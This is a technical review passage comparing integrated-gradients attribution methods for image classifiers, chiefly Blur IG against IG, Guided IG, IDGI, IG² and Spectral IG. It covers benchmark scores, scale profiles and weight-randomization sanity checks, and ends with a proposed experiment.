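Kapishnikov and colleagues also used softmax information curves, which need no human annotation. The test starts from a blurred picture, restores the pixels with the highest attributions first, and tracks how quickly the network's score recovers as the picture regains information. On Open Images, IG scored 0.694, Blur IG 0.659 and Guided IG without anchors 0.634, the reverse of their order by AUC. With 40 anchors, Guided IG scored 0.734.

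### What hand-drawn boxes can measure

A bounding box shows whether the attributions fall on the labeled object, which helps catch maps that are mostly noise. But an attribution map is supposed to show what the network used, which may be something else. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, an accurate map highlights the water and scores poorly. If it recognizes a bird by its beak, an accurate map leaves most of the bird blank and scores lower than one that fills in the whole outline.

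The retina images raise the same problem. Xu and colleagues criticise IG for marking a bright spot caused by the camera and credit Blur IG for leaving it unmarked. A doctor would ignore the spot, but if the network had responded to it, IG's map would have been the more accurate explanation of the prediction.

Xu and colleagues made a better check on a photograph of a container that the network labelled "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. They found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour without the packaging label as "water jug", which suggests that the packaging label mattered. This is only one example, but it compares the map with the network's behaviour rather than a person's idea of the object.

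### Applying IDGI to the blur path

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) keeps a method's path but changes how each step's credit is shared out. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, split every step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles leaves the score unchanged to a first approximation, yet it still gives individual pixels positive and negative attributions. IDGI drops that part. If g is the gradient at one point on the path, pixel i receives

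(gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²) · (F at the next point − F at this point)

The attributions then add up exactly, however few steps there are, though IDGI gives up the axiom about weighted sums of networks.

IDGI removes the change in the pixel's own value from Blur IG's formula, so the Laplacian disappears from the attribution. The blur path then determines only where the program measures gradients and how much each step counts. This fits Singhi and Kumari's observation that, with IDGI, the maps became more patch-like and no longer traced the picture's edges.

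Yang and colleagues tested 11 networks, and IDGI improved Blur IG on all of them. On InceptionV3, IDGI raised Blur IG's AUC for finding the object from 0.696 to 0.790. It raised IG's more, from 0.679 to 0.811, and IG with IDGI beat Blur IG with IDGI on this measure on every network. Without IDGI the two were close. Blur IG scored higher on six networks, IG scored higher on four, and they tied on one.

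In their other scores, Blur IG's rank depends heavily on the test. In the insertion test, a program adds pixels to a black picture in order of attribution and records the network's score. Without IDGI, Blur IG did worse than both IG and Guided IG on all 11 networks. In the softmax information curves, which start from a blurred picture, Blur IG did better than both on all 11.

Which method wins depends on how the test measures a picture's information, not only on whether the test starts from that method's own kind of baseline. Those curves used the picture's compressed file size. When Yang and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity instead, still starting from a blurred picture, Blur IG fell behind IG on six of the 11 networks.

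Singhi and Kumari repeated most of this work on ten networks and found that IDGI slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score on three of them (MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2). They suspect residual connections, which carry signals past layers. But ResNet152V2 also has these connections, and there IDGI raised the score from 0.140 to 0.377. Their Blur IG scores are also strangely uneven, at 0.039 on VGG16 and 0.256 on the very similar VGG19, while Yang and colleagues got 0.192 and 0.206 on the same two networks. A difference in the set-up seems a more likely cause than the method.

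A more convincing explanation of why IDGI helps IG more than Blur IG is that most of the sharpening on the default blur path happens in roughly the last 10% of the steps. The score hardly changes before that, so most steps contribute almost nothing. No attempt was made to reproduce the object-finding scores, because the annotated dataset has three versions and the earlier papers don't state which one they used.

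The 2026 paper *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes IDGI as the method closest to its own.

### Newer paths

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) object to the blurred starting image because it depends only on the photograph. It therefore carries no counterfactual information, meaning it doesn't represent the features that would lead the network to predict another class. Their method changes the photograph step by step until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a reference picture from a different class. The changed picture becomes the baseline, and the steps become the path.

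This criticism is fair if the user wants to know why the network chose one label over another. Zhuo and Ge's main results don't include Blur IG, but Kim and colleagues compared it with IG² in their 2026 paper on Spectral IG, and Blur IG scored better in all nine combinations of dataset and network.

Spectral IG also goes from coarse to fine, but without blurring. It subtracts a black baseline from the photograph and treats each colour channel as a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into simple patterns, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. The path fades in the strongest patterns first, with some overlap so that nothing appears abruptly. If the overlap is complete, all the patterns fade in together and the method becomes ordinary IG.

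The partial sums can overshoot, so a pixel that is black at both ends of the path may brighten in between. Spectral IG can therefore assign attribution to black pixels, as Blur IG does, even though it starts from a black image.

Kim and colleagues' main score is the insertion score minus the matching score for deleting pixels. These are the ImageNet results:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
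|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

On all three networks, Blur IG ranked second of the ten methods tested. It also ranked second on ROAD, a version of the deletion test designed to stop the network from using the shape of the removed area as a clue. It even beat Spectral IG on pet photographs with one network, but it lost to plain IG on flowers with another. Blur IG and IG overlapped with bounding boxes almost equally, averaging 0.484 and 0.481 over the three networks. Guided IG, which had performed best on photographs in 2021, averaged only 0.437.

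These are the best results for Blur IG so far, but another experiment in the same paper suggests that the blur path contributes little to them. Kim and colleagues ran ordinary IG, which follows a straight path, from different baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18. It scored 0.156 from a black image and 0.304 from a blurred copy of the photograph. Blur IG scored 0.312 in the main comparison. That was a separate run, but IG from black scored almost the same in both, so the comparison is reasonable. Nearly all of Blur IG's advantage over IG on this network seems to come from where the path starts. Guided IG scored 0.332 when it started from the photograph's average colour.

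Going from coarse to fine doesn't guarantee a good score either. Kim and colleagues also built a path from cosine waves, starting with the lowest frequencies, and it averaged 0.273 over the nine combinations. Averaging their published scores the same way gives 0.288 for IG and 0.390 for Blur IG.

One criticism of Blur IG is that it marks mainly the object's outline, since the blur path emphasizes high-contrast edges. Another weakness is the sign of its attributions. When Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, Blur IG scored higher than Guided IG on insertion minus deletion (0.199 to 0.133). When they ranked pixels by positive attributions only, Guided IG scored higher (0.104 to 0.085). They also removed sets of pixels and compared the change in the network's output with the sets' total attributions. The correlation was 0.036 for Guided IG and 0.003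 for Blur IG, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Blur IG may therefore be better at showing which pixels matter than at showing whether they raised or lowered the score.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on three convolutional networks whose designs are about a decade old, so the ranking may not carry over to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They also tried the blur path on transformers that classify sentences, smoothing the numbers that represent the words, but IG scored higher in all four tests.

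## Scale readings and sanity checks: does the map reflect the network?

Each step of the blur path corresponds to one value of σ, so Blur IG can divide its attributions by blur level as well as by pixel. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier methods because it should reveal the scale at which a network recognizes an object. In their main example, which uses Inception-ResNet-v2, most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" accumulates as σ falls from 6 to 3, while most of the attribution for "maltese dog" accumulates as σ falls from 3 to 0. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since dogs and bridges fill about the same share of their photographs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the network can recognize a bridge from coarse features but needs fine detail to tell a Maltese from other breeds.

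### The scale profile is a prediction curve

Completeness gives a simpler description of these results. The derivation is not in the paper, although its caption for the dog and bridge plots does call them "prediction trends". Write L_σ for the photograph at blur σ. By the chain rule, adding up the attributions of all pixels at one blur level gives the rate at which the network's score changes with blur:

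Σ (∂F/∂L) · (∂L/∂σ) = dF(L_σ)/dσ

Integrating from a coarse level b down to a finer level a gives

total attribution between b and a = F(L_a) − F(L_b)

The scale profile is just the network's score on a series of blurred photographs. You can plot it without computing a gradient, by running the network on each photograph and recording the score. IDGI on the same blur path would give the same profile, because its attributions also add up to the change in score at every step.

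Unlike a prediction curve, the gradients show where in the image the features that affect the prediction are at each level of blur. For a jackfruit, Xu and colleagues found that the attributions at heavy blur marked the stem and overall shape, while those at light blur marked the spiky texture.

The curve is still informative, but reading it as "the scale at which the network recognizes a dog" is generous. ImageNet consists mostly of sharp photographs. If the score for a blurred Maltese is low, the coarse shape may not be enough to identify the breed, or the network may never have learned to identify it without visible fur. Training a copy of the network on blurred pictures would help separate these explanations. If the copy recognized the dog at σ = 6, the original curve would partly reflect a gap in the training data.

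The profile also depends on the other labels. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds and only a few kinds of bridge, so the score for "maltese dog" can stay low until the picture is sharp enough to rule out the other breeds. A profile for all the breeds together might well rise at a coarser scale. Also, σ isn't a pure measure of size, because faint features disappear at lower blur than high-contrast ones, as Xu and colleagues note.

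The order in which features appear along the path also affects the profile. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that c measures an animal's coarse shape and d its fur, each from 0 to 1, and that the score is c · d, which is high only when both are present. The blur path raises c to 1 while d is still 0, so the score stays at 0 and c gets no attribution. The score then rises to 1 as d does, so the profile attributes all of it to the fur, even though the network depends equally on both.

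### High notes and low notes

The violin example concerns a different kind of frequency, pitch, which corresponds to height in the network's picture of the sound. The audio network labelled one recording both "violin" and "music". For "violin", the attributions added up to a positive number in the upper half of the picture and a negative one in the lower half, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. For "music", the upper half was negative and the lower half positive. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined seven violin clips.

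The researchers had expected the "violin" and "music" maps to match, assuming that the network recognizes music by recognizing the violin, so the difference between them is interesting. But that difference comes from position in the picture, not from the blur level, and an IG map of the same clip could be read the same way. A direct check would be to filter out the high notes, which should lower the "violin" score more than the "music" score.

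The ratio of −33 to 1 that Xu and colleagues give for "music" is also odd, and probably a misprint. If the high frequencies come first in the ratio, as they do for "violin", the total attribution is strongly negative, and by completeness the blurred clip must score higher for "music" than the sharp one. Yet they report that confidence in "music" starts high and that the network predicts "silence" once the clip is blurred enough.

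### Scoring the scales directly

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which measures the importance of each scale more directly. Any image is a weighted sum of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns, each with its own position and size. WAM scores these weights, or coefficients, instead of pixels. Adding up the scores of all wavelets of one size gives the importance of that scale.

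One version of WAM applies IG to the coefficients, usually starting with all of them at zero. Because the wavelet transform is linear, increasing all the coefficients at the same rate fades in the picture from black. WAM then runs the network on the same images as ordinary IG and differs only in how it divides the score. Coarse and fine detail appear together, so in the example above c and d would get half each. The score of each scale also depends on the gradients, since the prediction curve alone doesn't determine it.

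Kasmi and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet with three that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with tiny changes to the picture. On average over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network relied more on fine scales than the other three. Earlier studies had found the same by removing frequency bands from the pictures, so WAM's scale readings have some independent support. The support for Blur IG's scale readings comes from two labels and a plausible expectation about them.

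They also reset the layers of a ResNet-18 to their initial random values, starting with the first layer, and compared the WAM maps before and after. The correlation fell substantially, but less for the IG version than for a version based on SmoothGrad. They attribute this to a preference for coarse patterns that even random networks have. Another possible cause is that the IG version multiplies each gradient by its coefficient, and the coarse coefficients of photographs tend to be large. Either way, part of a scale profile can exist before the network is trained.

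### What randomization does to an IG map

The same worry applies to location. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares the attribution maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. If the map hardly changes in either case, it can't help anyone debug the network or find out what it learned from its data.

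Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers had randomized weights.

IG's results were mixed. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the IG map for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when they used absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In the label test on handwritten digits, the signs similarly changed but the digit remained easy to see.

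The cause is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula, which is the same for every network. Multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves something that still looks like the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found a second source of structure. Even a single random convolution, followed by ReLU units and a sum, has gradients that trace edges, because units near an edge switch on in a different pattern from those in a flat area.

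### A prediction for Blur IG

Xu and colleagues did not run either test, and no published randomization test appears to include Blur IG, so what follows is a prediction.

Because Blur IG's Laplacian factor is the same for every network, wide flat areas should stay near zero whatever the weights are, and edges should survive. A linear network makes this exact. If F is the sum of wᵢxᵢ, its gradient is the same everywhere on the path, and the attribution of pixel i is

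wᵢ · (xᵢ − Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is the pixel's value in the most blurred image

With random weights, the map is a noisy copy of the difference between the photograph and its blurred version. If the path starts at σ = 50, that difference includes whole objects that are lighter or darker than their surroundings, while at σ = 10 it is closer to an outline. Real networks aren't linear, and random gradients of the kind Adebayo and colleagues describe would add their own edges.

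Whether Blur IG would fail the test depends on whether the tester keeps the signs when comparing the maps. Suppose half the pixels are flat, so their multiplier is zero, and the multipliers of the rest are all equally large. Suppose also that two unrelated networks have independent, normally distributed gradients. The correlation between their maps is then zero with the signs and 0.47 without them, by a calculation that is not in any of these papers. One drawing function in PAIR's library discards the signs, so people who use it would see the correlated versions of the maps.

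The attributions may still be correct. In the linear network, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its distance from the starting value, so the map is correct for the random network too. In practice, though, a clean outline of a bird looks like evidence that the network recognized the bird, and the map for a random network might show a similar outline.

### Replies to the tests

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the surviving structure comes from the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ. They computed IG on an Inception network with and without the multiplier while randomizing the layers from the top. From the third layer on, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while those with it still showed the picture. SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, was about half as high without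 the multiplier. On a text classifier, the multiplier made little difference, partly because word embeddings have no visible structure to pass on. They recommend that users compare their maps with and without the multiplier.

The same comparison is easy to make for Blur IG by averaging the gradients along the blur path without the Laplacian. The result no longer satisfies completeness. IDGI also leaves out the Laplacian and keeps completeness, but each of its steps gives every pixel a score of the same sign.

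Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the tests. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it as well. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't show that the method is faulty. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the middle.

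Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer differs from the obvious one. In one task, each picture combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test in 2018, now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. They take their result as a sign that the test may be too weak to separate methods, though they tried only Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient.

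*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) builds on criticism of these checks that Binder and colleagues published in 2023. The usual similarity measures favour noisy methods, because two noisy maps have low similarity even if the network's weights contribute little to the difference. Randomizing from the top down also leaves the early layers intact, and these continue to pass on features of the picture.

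Hedström and colleagues propose two changes. The first averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods, so part of their earlier success had come from noise. The second replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much the entropy, or disorder, of a histogram of the attribution values rises when all the weights are random. They tested ten methods, including IG but not Blur IG. Every method's maps changed to some degree, and no method was consistently best.

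The entropy version would not settle the question for Blur IG, though, because a histogram doesn't record where the values are. Shuffling all the pixels of a map would leave its score unchanged, so the score can't be used to tell whether the edges remain.

More recent tests confirm that the result depends heavily on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one kind of map seemed to clearly fail by one measure but not by another. After full randomization, its cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches before and after was 0.109, about what chance would give. IG changed the most in that study, with a cosine of 0.628. It also had the lowest correlation with its randomized maps among the methods that *READ* (2026) tested on video networks. These results are better than IG's reputation from 2018 would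 suggest, though noise may explain part of the change in its maps.

On heart recordings, *Signal or noise?* found that correlation fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not quite as far for SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient method called Saliency. Saliency usually means the gradient's absolute value, which discards the sign, and that may be part of the reason.

Researchers still use the original procedure, but with reservations. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) randomize the last three layers of a VGG16 and treat the result as one diagnostic among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass both tests and still be useless for the task at hand.

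### Networks that follow a known rule

A stricter test is to train a network to follow a known rule and see whether the map recovers it. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, did this with the SMERF benchmark. Its pictures show some combination of a white letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. One rule is that the answer is yes only if both boxes are present. They checked on new pictures that the network followed the rule, then measured what share of the attribution fell on the objects that mattered.

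IG was among the best methods. When one object decided the answer, it usually put more than half of its attribution in the right place. When the rule involved several objects, it only just reached half on average and clearly failed on some kinds of picture. Its maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not tell from them which rule the network was following. The methods' worst results got even worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums.

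Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar included an edge detector as a baseline but did not test Blur IG. The order effect suggests that, on the rule with two boxes, Blur IG would probably assign most of the credit to the small box. That box is 4 pixels wide and the large one is 10, so the small box appears later on the blur path. The stadium backgrounds would be a harder test because they contain many edges unrelated to the answer.

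### The experiment that is missing

Yona and Greenfeld's paired pictures would be the best material for testing Blur IG. Both halves contain edges, so over many pairs the Laplacian alone should split the attribution about evenly between the object that decides the label and the one that doesn't. A researcher would train perhaps five networks from different random starts, because *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) found that even SmoothGrad maps can vary between training runs. The researcher would also give five more networks random weights in every layer and train another five on shuffled labels.

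For each network, the researcher would compute Blur IG with the Laplacian, without it, and with IDGI. Each version should be run with the path starting at σ = 50, PAIR's default, and again at σ = 10, as in *FRInGe* (2026). A dummy map, made by replacing the gradients in the Blur IG formula with random noise, would show what the photograph contributes by itself.

The comparison needs reference points. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) compares its randomization results with a ceiling, the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of trained classifiers, and a floor, the agreement with the map of a different image of the same class. For Blur IG, the ceiling would be the agreement between maps from separately trained networks. The dummy map would make a better floor than the map of a different image because it has the same edges as the map under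 test. The researcher should report rank correlations with and without signs, and the overlap of the top tenth of pixels, after averaging over noisy copies of the input.

If the trained networks' maps match one another no better than they match the dummy, and about half of their attribution falls on the irrelevant object, Blur IG mostly shows the photograph. If they match one another much better and concentrate on the deciding object, while the maps from random weights and shuffled labels do not, the gradients determine which edges appear, and it matters little that some edges remain after randomization. If the version without the Laplacian separates the two objects better than the full method, it is the better choice for users who want to know what the network relied on.
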